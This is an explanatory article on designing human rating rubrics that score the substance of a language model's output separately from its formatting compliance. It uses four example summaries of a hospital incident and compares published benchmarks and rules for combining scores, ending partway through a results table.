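# Scoring task completion and formatting compliance separately in human ratings of language model outputs

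## What raters are asked to judge, and on what scales

In human rating of language model outputs, people read what a model wrote and record a judgement of it, usually as a number or a choice from a short list. Companies and researchers rely on it where no program can check the answer, as with a summary or a piece of advice. The judgement often covers both substance (whether the facts, reasoning and coverage do what the prompt asked) and form (whether the response kept to the rules on layout, length and structure). Depending on the guidelines, raters give one score for both or score each on a separate scale.

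Some ratings are used to compare models. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, had professionals from 44 occupations rank unlabelled pieces of work on the same request, which took over an hour per comparison. Other ratings become training data. The data company Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on these workers. One of them, a former content marketer, first joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. She then scored chatbot conversations, partly on how well the chatbot followed instructions and partly on whether its tone was right. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a similar workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, and recent graduates with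 advanced degrees.

Raters can also judge whether work is good enough to accept. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had raters decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work on a real freelance project.

Researchers now use human raters less and judge models more. Judge models are language models that score responses in place of people. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation. The share of papers that used human evaluation fell from 51 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2025, while the share that used judge models reached 46 percent.

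### Rubrics and scales

A rubric is the set of written criteria and scales that raters use to score a response. A criterion is one separately scored item in the rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, and an analytic rubric yields a score for each of several dimensions. An atomic rubric breaks quality into statements that the rater marks yes or no, without scoring degree.

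Those yes-or-no answers form a binary scale. Raters for *UpBench* (2025), a test built on freelance job posts, mark each acceptance criterion pass or fail, or skip it if it does not apply or they lack the tools to judge it. They are instructed to ignore any quality beyond the stated criteria.

An ordinal scale has three or more ordered levels, such as 1 to 5. The steps need not be equal. A 2 may be usable where a 1 is useless, while a 5 may differ from a 4 only in polish. Raters need anchors, which are descriptions of what each level means. In an example from *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), a 5 for adequacy means that the whole text matches the required information in the source, and a 1 means that the text is irrelevant and covers none of it.

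A single anchor can mix two questions, such as whether the work meets the brief and how good it is. On the three-point scale that Mazeika and colleagues used, level 1 covers work that a client would reject and that either falls short of the brief or is much worse than a professional's. Level 2 is acceptable work, and level 3 is better than the professional's. The published success rate counts levels 2 and 3 together, which turns the ordinal scale into a binary one.

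*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021), a form for documenting rating studies, lists alternatives to rating scales, including ranking, counting errors, editing the text, and agreeing or disagreeing with a statement about it. Researchers who fill in the form also report whether their raters are experts in the subject, such as nurses who judge computer-written intensive-care reports. Expertise may matter more for judging content than formatting, since counting bullet points takes no subject knowledge.

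### Four summaries of one incident

Take a prompt that asks for a summary of a hospital incident report in exactly three bullet points, each under 20 words, naming no patient. The incident report records that a patient received a blood thinner twice because two nurses were working from different copies of the medication chart. Response A reads:

- A patient received two doses of a blood thinner within one hour.
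- Two nurses had worked from different copies of the medication chart.
- The patient recovered, and the ward now keeps a single electronic chart.

Response B gives the same facts in one paragraph. Response C has three neat bullets, but the second blames a wrong label from the pharmacy. Response D is a paragraph that also blames the label.

| Response | Substance | Stated format |
|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Three short bullets |
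| B | Right | One paragraph |
| C | Wrong cause | Three short bullets |
| D | Wrong cause | One paragraph |

If raters give each response a single mark from 1 to 5, A earns a 5 and D a 1. B and C each get one thing right and one thing wrong, so a rater could reasonably give both a 3, and someone who sees only that mark can't tell which fault the response has. A single pass-or-fail mark hides even more, because B, C and D all fail. Yet the two faults differ greatly in how hard they are to fix and how much harm they can do. Anyone can split B into bullets in a minute without opening the incident report. Correcting C requires the report, and a ward that trusts C will work on fixing its labels while two copies of the chart stay in use.

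*GDPval* shows the same loss of information at scale. Its headline figure was the share of comparisons in which experts judged a model's work as good as or better than a human professional's. To learn why models lost, Patwardhan and colleagues had to group the experts' written reasons afterwards. Claude, Gemini and Grok models lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. That finding suggested a fix, which was to prompt GPT-5 to check its work and inspect its layouts. With this prompt, the stray black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also included checks for correctness, so better formatting may not account for the whole gain.

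### Three qualities and their neighbours

Task completion is how far the substance of a response does what the prompt asked. Formatting compliance is whether the response follows stated rules on layout, length, structure or file format. A and B match on task completion, and A and C match on formatting compliance. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) make almost the same distinction in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, writing that a model can be "accurate but non-compliant, or compliant but inaccurate". Their example is a business summary limited to 100 words.

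Presentation quality is how clear and pleasing a response looks, and it is separate from both task completion and formatting compliance. If a prompt asks for three bullets, a well-written paragraph could score high on presentation despite breaking the rule. Three bullets full of hospital ward abbreviations could comply fully and still be hard to read. When a prompt states no formatting rule, raters can still score presentation but have no compliance to score.

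*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) distinguishes correctness criteria from goodness criteria, which helps to explain why compliance and presentation suit different scales. An output fully meets a correctness criterion when it contains none of a known set of errors. Goodness criteria have no such upper limit. Raters can judge "exactly three bullets" with a yes or no because it is a matter of correctness. Clarity is a matter of goodness, since a clear text could usually be clearer still, so it suits an ordinal scale.

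Goodness also leaves more room for taste. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, separates factual criteria from delivery criteria. Its researchers' scores correlated with a judge model's at 0.96 on the factual criteria and 0.78 on delivery. The researchers attributed the gap to delivery being more subjective and to both they and the model applying the criteria inconsistently. The gap remained even though they had repeatedly reworded the delivery criteria to bring the two sets of scores closer together.

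The prompt's last rule, to name no patient, falls under task completion because it concerns what information the summary may contain. If a copy of A began with the patient's name, it would still be three short bullets and comply fully with the formatting rules, but its task completion would be lower, perhaps drastically. Instruction-following benchmarks also classify such rules as content constraints. *XIFBench* (2025) defines these as rules on what to include or exclude, and *EIFBENCH* (2025) lists both exclusions and privacy under content.

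The papers classify other rules less consistently. *XIFBench* puts length and item counts in a numerical category, separate from format. *MulDimIF* (2025) also separates length from format, and it classifies punctuation as content. *EIFBENCH* classifies grammar as format. For the hospital summary, the word limit fits most naturally with the bullets, because a rater can check both without knowing what happened on the ward.

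A scale for "following instructions" does not make any of these divisions. The 21 constraints that Purpura and colleagues test include short paragraphs and a required file structure, but also correct prices, evidence for every claim and no contradictions. Under that list, a marketing email with a wrong price would be marked down for compliance, although the error is factual.

### Where the line fails

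JSON is a text format of labelled fields that programs read. If a hospital database expects summaries in JSON, one missing bracket can make a summary unreadable to the program, however accurate its content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the content scores to zero whenever a response fails to parse or breaks the schema, which specifies the fields and data types the program expects. Human clients face the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6 percent of the AI deliverables in their failure analysis.

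Invalid formatting can make good content unusable, but valid JSON is no evidence that the content is right. Singh and colleagues describe a record in which the source supports "country music artist" and the model returned "American country music artist", which every schema validator accepts. Across 21 models, schema compliance was nearly perfect, but the best model got only 83.0 percent of values exactly right on text sources. Exact matching is harsh, since "United States" scores zero where the reference answer is "American", and the team works for a vendor whose own model is among the 21. Neither limitation changes the finding that valid output can be wrong. *LLMStructBench* (2026), a test on everyday emails, likewise scores a document's validity separately from the accuracy of what the model extracted.

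Task completion and formatting are hard to separate for a sonnet, because its form is much of what the user asked for. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, note that forms such as the sonnet and the haiku have definitions concrete enough for automatic checks. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024), GPT-4 was asked for a limerick, which usually has five lines, and wrote five four-line stanzas of comic social commentary. Calling that a completed task with a formatting slip seems wrong, since the user received no limerick. Even so, a rubric can keep two scores. The evaluation of *Shaer* (2026), a system that writes Arabic poetry, measures metre and the number of half-lines separately from semantic and literary quality. The guideline has to specify which scale raters should mark down when the form is missing.

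A value's position in a table can be part of its meaning. If the hospital asks for two columns, the dose prescribed and the dose given, and the response swaps them, every number is right and the layout is tidy, but the table reports a different error. This is a failure of substance, and Singh and colleagues treat the JSON equivalent the same way. They count right values in the wrong order as wrong because the order is part of the answer in a receipt or a timeline.

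*BankerToolBench* (2026), a test on investment banking work, had bankers compare pairs of deliverables on formatting, accuracy and overall quality. Many later acknowledged that they had forgotten to check whether key spreadsheet values came from formulas or were typed in as fixed numbers. The two look the same on screen, but a typed number will not change when a banker revises an assumption.

Belz and colleagues found that criteria about form (how something is said) are usually easy to tell from criteria about content (what is said). But they warn that when raters compare the meaning of two texts, the guideline must explicitly separate form from content, including whether the order of the content matters, as in the case of the swapped columns.

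### Agreement, chance and the right question

Rater agreement is how closely scores match when several people score the same responses. High agreement is a sign of reliability, meaning that another rater would probably have given similar scores. But raters can also match by chance, and often do when nearly every response deserves the same score.

When almost all the work is rejected, raters can agree most of the time by chance. In the Remote Labor Index, raters agreed 94.4 percent of the time on whether to accept a piece of work, at a point when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Two people who each accepted 3 percent of the work at random would agree about 94 percent of the time. The actual raters examined the files and wrote justifications, but the raw percentage would have been about the same if they had guessed in this way. When they compared two AI deliverables and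 had three answers to choose from, they agreed 56.9 percent of the time against 33 percent by chance, which is better evidence of shared judgement. Had the agents succeeded on about 40 percent of projects, two raters who accepted work at random at that rate would have agreed only about half the time, and 94 percent would have been impressive. Measures such as kappa subtract the agreement expected by chance.

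Agreement after that subtraction does not show that the ratings are valid, meaning that they measure the right thing. Belz and colleagues cite an evaluation that defined "fluency" as being grammatical and syntactically well formed. Raters might agree closely under that definition, but they would be measuring grammar, and a grammatical sentence can still be far from fluent. A rubric can also miss what matters even when each of its items works. In early trials, Mazeika and colleagues found that work could satisfy a detailed project rubric and still fall below professional standards, especially in design, so they switched to an overall judgement.

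If two raters judge the four hospital summaries on the single question "Does the response follow the instructions?" and both answer by counting bullets, they will pass A and C, fail B and D, and agree on every response. The scores will have perfect inter-rater reliability, even though the summary with the wrong cause has passed.

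## How published guidelines divide substance from format

The two raters who passed the summary with the wrong cause followed their guideline, which contained one question, and answering that question could not reveal the error.

Published guidelines score substance and format in four ways: on a single scale, on several ordinal scales, with an overall score plus yes/no flags, or with a checklist instead of scales. Researchers wrote several of these guidelines for judge models, but a badly worded scale level causes the same trouble for human raters.

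### One scale for both

In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) produced training data without the cost of human raters by having GPT-4 rate 255,864 responses from 17 models. Their instruction-following template divides each prompt into a task goal (the intended outcome) and restrictions (style, format and required methods), but GPT-4 gave a single score from 1 to 5 for both.

An irrelevant response scores 1, and a response that addresses one aspect poorly scores 2. A score of 4 allows minor deviations, and a score of 5 requires meeting every requirement. A response scores 3, "Partial Compliance", if it meets either the goal or the restrictions but neglects the other, or if it acknowledges both but deviates slightly.

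In the hospital example, B has the right facts but neglects the bullets. It can therefore get the same score of 3 as C, which keeps the bullets but gets the cause wrong. A better summary, with the right cause, one vague phrase and a 21-word bullet, might score 3 or 4, because the template does not define the difference between the "slight deviations" of level 3 and the "minor deviations" of level 4.

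A 3 for instruction following can also mean that an answer lacks detail. In an example from Cui and colleagues, a user asks when it is best to take vitamin D supplements and sets no rule about format. With no restrictions to check, GPT-4 rated the answers on coverage, giving one a 3 for lack of detail and another a 4 because it could have explained more.

Cui and colleagues described every rating level so that GPT-4 would not apply "variable and subjective standards". The descriptions may well prevent that, but if B and C both consistently receive a 3, readers still can't tell from the scores which one has the wrong cause.

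### Several ordinal scales side by side

Instruction following was one of four scales in that project. GPT-4 also scored truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness from 1 to 5, because Cui and colleagues expected separate questions to be less ambiguous and easier to answer. B and C would get different truthfulness scores, since only C contains a false statement.

The same false statement could also lower the helpfulness score, because Cui and colleagues describe a helpful response as useful and correct, and a summary with the wrong cause is not correct. It could lower the instruction-following score too, because the summary misses the task goal. One error could therefore reduce three of the four scores. Lowering two or more scores for the same fault is a double penalty, and it arises whenever the definitions of neighbouring scales overlap.

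Cui and colleagues have some evidence that splitting the judgement helps. They trained reward models, which predict the response people will prefer, on two versions of GPT-4's ratings. One version averaged the four scores, and the other used a single overall score from 1 to 10. On a set of human comparisons between answers to questions, the model trained on the averages predicted people's choices 65.2 percent of the time, against 62.0 percent for the other. On three further sets, the two models were within about one percentage point of each other. As Cui and colleagues acknowledge, the gain may come from comparing responses side by side, because GPT-4 saw four responses at once when it gave the separate scores but only one at a time when it gave the overall score.

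The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) comes closer to separating substance from format. Its rubric for summaries, written for a judge model, scores informativeness and conciseness on separate scales from 1 to 5. However, both scales include a one-sentence limit. A summary must fit all the essential information into one sentence to earn a 5 for informativeness, and the lowest level for conciseness also mentions breaking the one-sentence requirement. A summary that covers everything in two sentences could therefore lose marks on both scales.

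Most of the prompts do not state the rubric's one-sentence rule. The request for a summary has three versions, and in the English and French examples only one of them asks for a single sentence. A judge that applies the rubric to the other two would penalise a model for not following an instruction that was not in its prompt.

The informativeness scale also has no obvious level for C, which covers most of the incident but identifies the wrong label as the cause. Levels 3 and 4 allow "minor inaccuracies", and levels 1 and 2 concern missing points and irrelevant details, so no level describes a serious inaccuracy. One rater might choose 3 because the general idea is there, and another might choose 1 because a critical point is missing.

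The Salamandra team switched from a five-level scale to a binary one for four other criteria. While writing the descriptions, they found that five levels divided some criteria too finely for even human experts to score accurately. The binary criteria ask whether a mathematical answer is correct, whether a paraphrase is grammatical and in the right language, whether it conveys the full meaning of the original, and whether an answer is relevant to the question. Three of these four concern substance, so yes/no scales are used for substance as well as format. The team based this choice on their experience of drafting the rubric and did not test whether people scored more consistently with two levels than with five.

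For mathematics, the guidelines usefully separate the correctness of the answer, which is a yes/no question, from the quality of the reasoning, which is rated from 1 to 5. A well-argued solution with an error in the last line can fail on correctness and still earn credit for its reasoning.

### An overall score with yes/no flags

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote examples and ranked responses to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. To evaluate the results, raters used one form to score the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7 and answer 11 yes/no questions about it.

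Two of those questions separate the task from its constraints. One flags a response that "fails to follow the correct instruction / task", and the other records whether the response satisfies a constraint in the instruction. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a request for two paragraphs or fewer. A third flag marks hallucination, meaning invented information.

With these flags, a rater could record that B attempts the right task but breaks a constraint. C meets the constraint on bullets, but its pharmacy label is made up. The flags would still show the difference between the two summaries even if both received a 4 for overall quality.

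The constraint flag covers content as well as format. A patient's name in the summary would also violate a constraint in the prompt, and a "no" from the rater would not show whether the fault was the name or the number of bullets. A "yes" also means failure on the flag for following the task but success on the constraint flag, so a hurried rater could easily tick the wrong box.

Ouyang and colleagues used the flags to identify what had improved. On tasks such as summarising, where the response should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's responses contained invented information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for the older GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more often. Most of the other flags, including those for sexual content, violence and moral judgements, were raised too rarely to show a significant difference between models.

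Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how someone might use it. They replaced the question with narrower ones, including whether the response would be inappropriate from a customer assistant and whether it denigrated a protected group. A flag for "bad formatting" would have a similar weakness, because raters would have to guess what the user minded. They would have to guess much less with a specific flag such as "uses more than two paragraphs".

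Raters also needed a rule about which criteria to prioritize in the overall score. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training data, but told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A high overall rating therefore depended partly on which instructions the raters had.

### Checklists of yes/no items

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, scores responses against separate criteria instead of an overall scale. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A model usually does the grading, but physicians also judged 29,511 responses against 34 shared criteria, marking each criterion as met or not met. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) counts 60,896 of these physician grades.

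Each HealthBench criterion belongs to one of five axes, which Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) list in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* as accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. They used HealthBench to evaluate a medical assistant they make. They place a requested format under instruction following and clear structure under communication quality, which matches the distinction between formatting compliance and presentation quality. In their survey, Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish between rubrics that extract checkable constraints from a prompt and rubrics that grade general qualities.

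The instruction-following axis still mixes form with substance, because it also covers whether a response addresses the part of the prompt the user specified. A single item can mix them too. In one worked example, Ravichandran and colleagues give five points to a response that "follows format and task requirements". Response B meets half of that item, but a rater who can only tick yes or no can't record that.

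The stated reason for using the checklist is transparency, since anyone can see which behaviour gained or lost points. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The grader adds up the points for every criterion the response meets, including the negative ones, and divides the sum by the total of all positive points on the checklist. Results below zero count as zero.

One of their examples concerns a doctor whose haemophilia patient is still bleeding. The rubric has four items:

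- The response tells the doctor to call for emergency help in the first one or two sentences (+10).
- It fails to direct the doctor to emergency help (−10).
- It mentions fluid resuscitation (+7).
- It gives a specific dose of clotting factor (+8).

The tested response mentioned fluids but neither emergency help nor a dose. It earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, which counts as zero. If it had opened with advice to get emergency help, it would have earned 17 points and a score of 0.68. If that advice had appeared in the last paragraph instead, the response would have avoided the penalty but missed the bonus, and scored 0.28.

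Together, the two yes/no items about emergency help form an ordinal scale with three levels, early, late and absent. They also give the position of a sentence as much weight as a major medical point. That seems right in an emergency, where the doctor may act before reading to the end, but it means an item about placement can count as substance rather than format.

*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) scores answers about women's health on 23 criteria, of which 19 are binary and four have three levels to allow partial credit. The formatting item adds up to two points or subtracts one, while the item on unsafe advice adds six or subtracts five. Maurya and colleagues chose these weights so that a well-formatted but dangerous response could not score well.

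Under this scoring, a response can give unsafe advice and still score well. Points run from −58 to 92, a range of 150. Failing only the item on unsafe advice costs 11 points, which leaves a score of 92.7 percent, far above the 80 percent that Maurya and colleagues count as correct. Failing only the formatting item leaves 98 percent. A dangerous answer would usually fail other items too, such as the one on the core clinical conclusion, so real scores would often be lower. GPT-5.4 still came third of 22 models, with an average of 66.8 percent, although the judge model found a safety failure in 47.5 percent of its responses.

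The formatting item's label, "Zero-shot compliance", is also unclear. "Zero-shot" normally means that a model received no worked examples. A rater who had only the label would not know whether to count headings, check the length or do something else.

### Rules that code can check

Many formatting rules do not need a human rater. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a short program can verify. The rules fall into 25 types, including an exact number of bullet points, a word limit and a ban on commas. Zhou and colleagues left out requests such as writing in a funny tone, because the standard for meeting them is unclear.

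A program can count the hospital summary's three bullets and the words in each, but it cannot determine why the patient received two doses. A program could still check some matters of substance, such as whether a summary contains the patient's name. IFEval includes rules about forbidden words, which can be checked the same way.

If a user asks for an email that ends with a particular sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, the extra asterisks may cause an exact text match to fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two results. Strict scoring tests the response as written. Loose scoring tests the original and seven altered versions, made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The response passes if any of the eight versions passes.

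Loose scoring allows a polite opening such as "Sure, here it is". It can also pass real failures, and Zhou and colleagues warn that removing a line may bring an overlong response under its word limit. In the hospital summary, if a model wrote four bullets, each on its own line, loose scoring would delete one and find the required three. Five bullets would also pass after the first and last were deleted, though a rater would fail both responses at a glance.

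In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6 percent of the rules under strict scoring and 85.4 percent under loose scoring, so the choice between them made little difference. Counting whole prompts made a larger difference, since GPT-4 followed every rule in only 76.9 percent of prompts under strict scoring.

Researchers still use these methods. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) tests on IFEval and a harder successor, IFBench, which has 58 types of rule. For rules that code cannot check, it uses a test scored by a judge model. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents Arabic models, reports strict and loose results but adds a gate, a rule that fails or caps the whole response if it misses one requirement. A response that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language scores zero, however many explicit instructions it follows. This prevents a model from earning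 credit for an incoherent response just because it has the required three bullets, but a fluent response with three bullets and the wrong cause would still pass.

### Testing format apart from content

Other formatting rules are too complicated for short programs to check. *FoFo* (Xia, Xing and colleagues, 2024) used 494 prompts to test whether models could produce documents such as prescriptions, manufacturing reports and legal citations in a specified format. One prompt asked for a prescription with the medicines in a table, lifestyle advice in bullets, and separate sections for laboratory tests and refills. GPT-4 judged whether each response met the format, regardless of its content, and a response failed if it missed a single requirement.

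Xia and colleagues wanted to measure format separately because a test that reports only overall success cannot show whether format was the problem. Their results support this reasoning, since OpenChat V3.2-super and WizardLM 13B V1.2 scored almost the same on two tests of general answers, but one passed 31.2 percent of the format prompts and the other 63.5 percent.

Xia and colleagues go further and conclude that following a format is independent of producing good content, but their table does not support so strong a claim. Eleven models have scores on both *FoFo* and MT-Bench, one of the general tests, and the rank correlation between them is about 0.79, so models that did well on one usually did well on the other. The argument for separate scores depends on the exceptions, which a combined score would hide.

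The test does not fully exclude content, either. Xia and colleagues examined one model's failures and found missing sections, including data analyses and theoretical discussions. Omitting a section that the prompt specified is a structural fault, but it also removes information. Raters who also scored the document for substance would need to know whether to count the omission again.

Five human experts checked 100 of GPT-4's judgements and agreed with 84. In all 16 disagreements, GPT-4 had passed a response that broke a rule, for example by leaving out a required address or giving too few examples. Such omissions are easy to miss when a judge gives a single verdict on a long list of requirements. A checklist with a separate box for each requirement would make the judge, whether a model or a person, check each one.

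Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) use separate judgements of this kind in *ReFormBench*. They wrote an acceptance criterion for each formatting rule, and two judge models answer yes or no for each rule and cite evidence from the response. When the judges disagree, people review a sample of the cases and pick the judgement with the better evidence. The rules cover 66 features, such as headings and closing remarks, and each feature has one rule that requires it and another that forbids it.

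Gao and colleagues also recorded how each model answered the same question without formatting rules, because a ban on bullets tests very little if the model would have written a paragraph anyway. The best of ten models succeeded about half the time when it had to depart from three of its usual choices in every version of the instructions. The study kept the harder prompts, so everyday failure rates are probably lower. Still, models in 2026 break formatting rules often enough that raters will find violations to record.

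### A two-scale rubric for the hospital summary

The hospital prompt asked for exactly three bullets, each under 20 words, naming no patient. A rubric for it can use an ordinal scale for substance and yes/no items for format. Raters answer the substance question first:

*Compare the summary with the incident report. How accurately and fully does it tell a reader what happened and why? Ignore bullets, paragraphs, length and appearance. If two levels fit, choose the lower one.*

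| Level | Substance |
|---|---|
| 5 | The summary gives the event, its cause and what followed. Every statement matches the incident report. |
| 4 | The event and its cause are right. A lesser detail is missing or wrong, such as the time between the doses. |
| 3 | The event or its cause is missing or too vague to act on. No important statement is false. |
| 2 | At least one statement that the ward might act on is false, or the summary names the patient. |
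| 1 | The summary describes a different incident, most of it is false, or it gives neither the event nor its cause. |

Level 2 covers the serious error that the Salamandra scale leaves out. It ranks below level 3 because a false cause can do more harm than a missing one. A manager who reads a summary with no cause will probably look for it in the incident report, but one who reads that the cause was a wrong label may believe it. Other tasks could justify a different order.

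Raters also copy out the statement that decided their score, or note what is missing. If one rater gives C a 2 and another gives it a 4, these notes show whether they disagreed about how serious the error was or one rater didn't notice it.

They then answer two questions about format:

| Item | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does the summary have exactly three bullet points? | Yes / No |
| Is every bullet point under 20 words? | Yes / No / Not applicable, if there are no bullets |

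The prompt states only two formatting rules, so there are only two items. An item on headings or bold text would penalise a response for something nobody requested. A response written as a paragraph already fails the item on bullets and has no bullets whose length a rater could check, so marking the length item "not applicable" avoids penalising it twice.

When a fault could seem to belong on either scale, raters ask whether an editor who had never seen the incident report could fix it without adding, removing or changing any information. If so, it is a formatting fault. Otherwise it is a fault of substance. An editor could split B into three bullets or tighten a 22-word bullet, so those faults are formatting. Correcting C's cause would change information and deleting a patient's name would remove some, so those faults are substance. If a summary has only two bullets and also omits the cause,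 raters record one fault on each scale.

The test does not define what counts as a bullet point. This rubric accepts dashes, dots and numbers at the start of a line, and it ignores an opening such as "Here is the summary". A stricter user might reject a numbered list. Either rule can work if the guideline states it and all raters follow it.

Raters score substance first because of the halo effect, the tendency for an impression of one quality to affect the scores for others. A rater who has just marked two formatting failures may judge the facts less generously. Once raters reach the format items, they cannot change the substance score. These steps are only a precaution, because raters see the layout as soon as they start reading. A program can answer both format questions in most cases, and people can decide the unusual ones.

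The four summaries receive these scores:

| Response | Substance | Exactly three bullets | Each under 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 5 | No | Not applicable |
| C | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 2 | No | Not applicable |

B and C no longer share a score, and the rater's notes on C identify the false statement about the label.

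## Combining the two scores or reporting them apart

The separate scores for the hospital summaries show what is wrong with each one. But someone who has to pick one summary, or rank twenty models, may want a single result, and the rule used to produce it can determine whether B (the accurate paragraph) ranks above C (the neat bullets with the wrong cause).

### The rules applied to the four summaries

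Let *s* be the substance score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1: *s* = (level − 1) / 4. A and B, at level 5, have *s* = 1, while C and D, at level 2, have *s* = 0.25. Let *f* be the format score, which is 1 if the summary meets every formatting rule that applies to it and 0 if it breaks any.

- **Weighted sum:** the score is *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *f*, where *w* is the weight on substance.
- **Gate on format:** the score is the weighted sum if *f* = 1, and zero otherwise.
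- **Gate on substance:** the score is the weighted sum if *s* is at least 0.75 (level 4), and zero otherwise.
- **Tie-breaker:** responses rank by *s*, and *f* matters only between responses with the same *s*.
- **Two numbers:** *s* and *f* stay separate, and a two-by-two table counts each combination.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.6 / 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
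| Weighted sum, 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Gate on format, 0.6 / 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Gate on substance, 0.6 / 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Tie-breaker | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Two numbers (*s*, *f*) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.25, 1 | 0.25, 0 |

B beats C when substance carries more than 4/7 of the weight, or about 57 percent, and the two tie at exactly 4/7. B therefore wins at 60 percent and loses at 50 or 55, but few people could explain why substance deserves 60 percent of a mark and not 55.

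The format gate fails B and leaves C in second place even though C gives the wrong cause. The substance gate fails C and D. Its threshold needs to be chosen as carefully as a weight, because a summary that leaves out the cause fails at level 4 but would pass at level 3.

Under the tie-breaker, good formatting can never make up for a lower substance level. With five levels, any weighted sum with *w* above 0.8 produces the same ranking, because one step of substance is then worth more than 0.2 and format is worth less than 0.2 in total. The drawback is that when a rater hesitates between a 4 and a 5 for substance, that choice can decide the order regardless of format. Format also counts only when substance scores tie, which would seldom happen if raters scored substance out of 100.

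Defining *f* as all-or-nothing is also a choice. A summary with three bullets, one of them 21 words long, gets *f* = 0 here but would get 0.5 if *f* were the share of rules it met. Gao and colleagues partly take the second approach. Their judges give no partial credit within a rule, but a response's total score is the number of rules it meets, from 0 to 3.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula for *s* makes every step between levels worth 0.25, but nothing in the rubric justifies equal steps. If level 2 were worth 0.35 instead of 0.25, C would score 0.61 at the 0.6/0.4 weights and overtake B. At equal weights, C beats B whenever level 2 is worth more than 0.

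Averaging over several responses also relies on equal steps between levels. Suppose one model writes two summaries, at levels 5 and 2, and another writes two at level 3. With equal steps, the first model averages 0.625 and the second 0.50. Someone who thinks a summary with a false cause is nearly worthless to a ward, and one with a missing cause does less damage, might instead value the five levels at 0, 0.05, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. The order of the levels is the same, but the first model now averages 0.525 and the second 0.60. Reporting how many summaries were at each level avoids the problem because it doesn't require assigning values to the levels.

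A score's influence on the ranking depends on how much the score varies as well as on its stated weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) makes this point about judge models, whose scores separate good from bad responses by a wide margin on some criteria and a narrow one on others, so that equally weighted criteria contribute unequally. The same can happen with human scores. If nearly every summary is at level 4 or 5 for substance and half of them break a formatting rule, then at equal weights substance changes the total by at most 0.125 and format changes it by 0.5, so the summaries are ranked mostly by format.

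*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes a rubric scored by a plain sum as an unordered checklist that ignores how criteria depend on each other. The hospital rubric handles one such dependency with a specific rule that gives a summary without bullets "not applicable" for bullet length.

### Two numbers and the table behind them

Two separate rates don't show how often a model gets both the substance and the format right in the same output. Suppose models X and Y each write 100 summaries, and each gets the substance right in 80 and the format right in 70. X could get both right in 70 summaries and Y in only 50.

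| | X, format met | X, format broken | Y, format met | Y, format broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance right | 70 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Substance wrong | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

All of X's neat summaries are accurate, but 20 of Y's 70 neat summaries are wrong, and a busy reader is least likely to question those. X also writes 70 summaries that need no further work, compared with 50 from Y. Only the two-by-two table shows these differences, and it requires no extra ratings once raters have scored both qualities on each response.

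Three studies from 2026 scored both task completion and formatting compliance, using programs or judge models. They show how far the two scores can diverge, but not how well human raters keep them apart.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, built a test called GSM8K-Format from school maths problems. The model had to return its solution and final number in a set JSON structure, with no other text. Format accuracy required the whole output to fit that structure, while task accuracy required only that a correct final number could be extracted from it. The test was meant to detect a side effect of steering, a method that changes a model's internal processing as it writes so that it gives more weight to instructions.

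| Method | Format accuracy (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA, tuned | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight, default settings | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| Kang and Kim's method | 99.1 | 86.9 |

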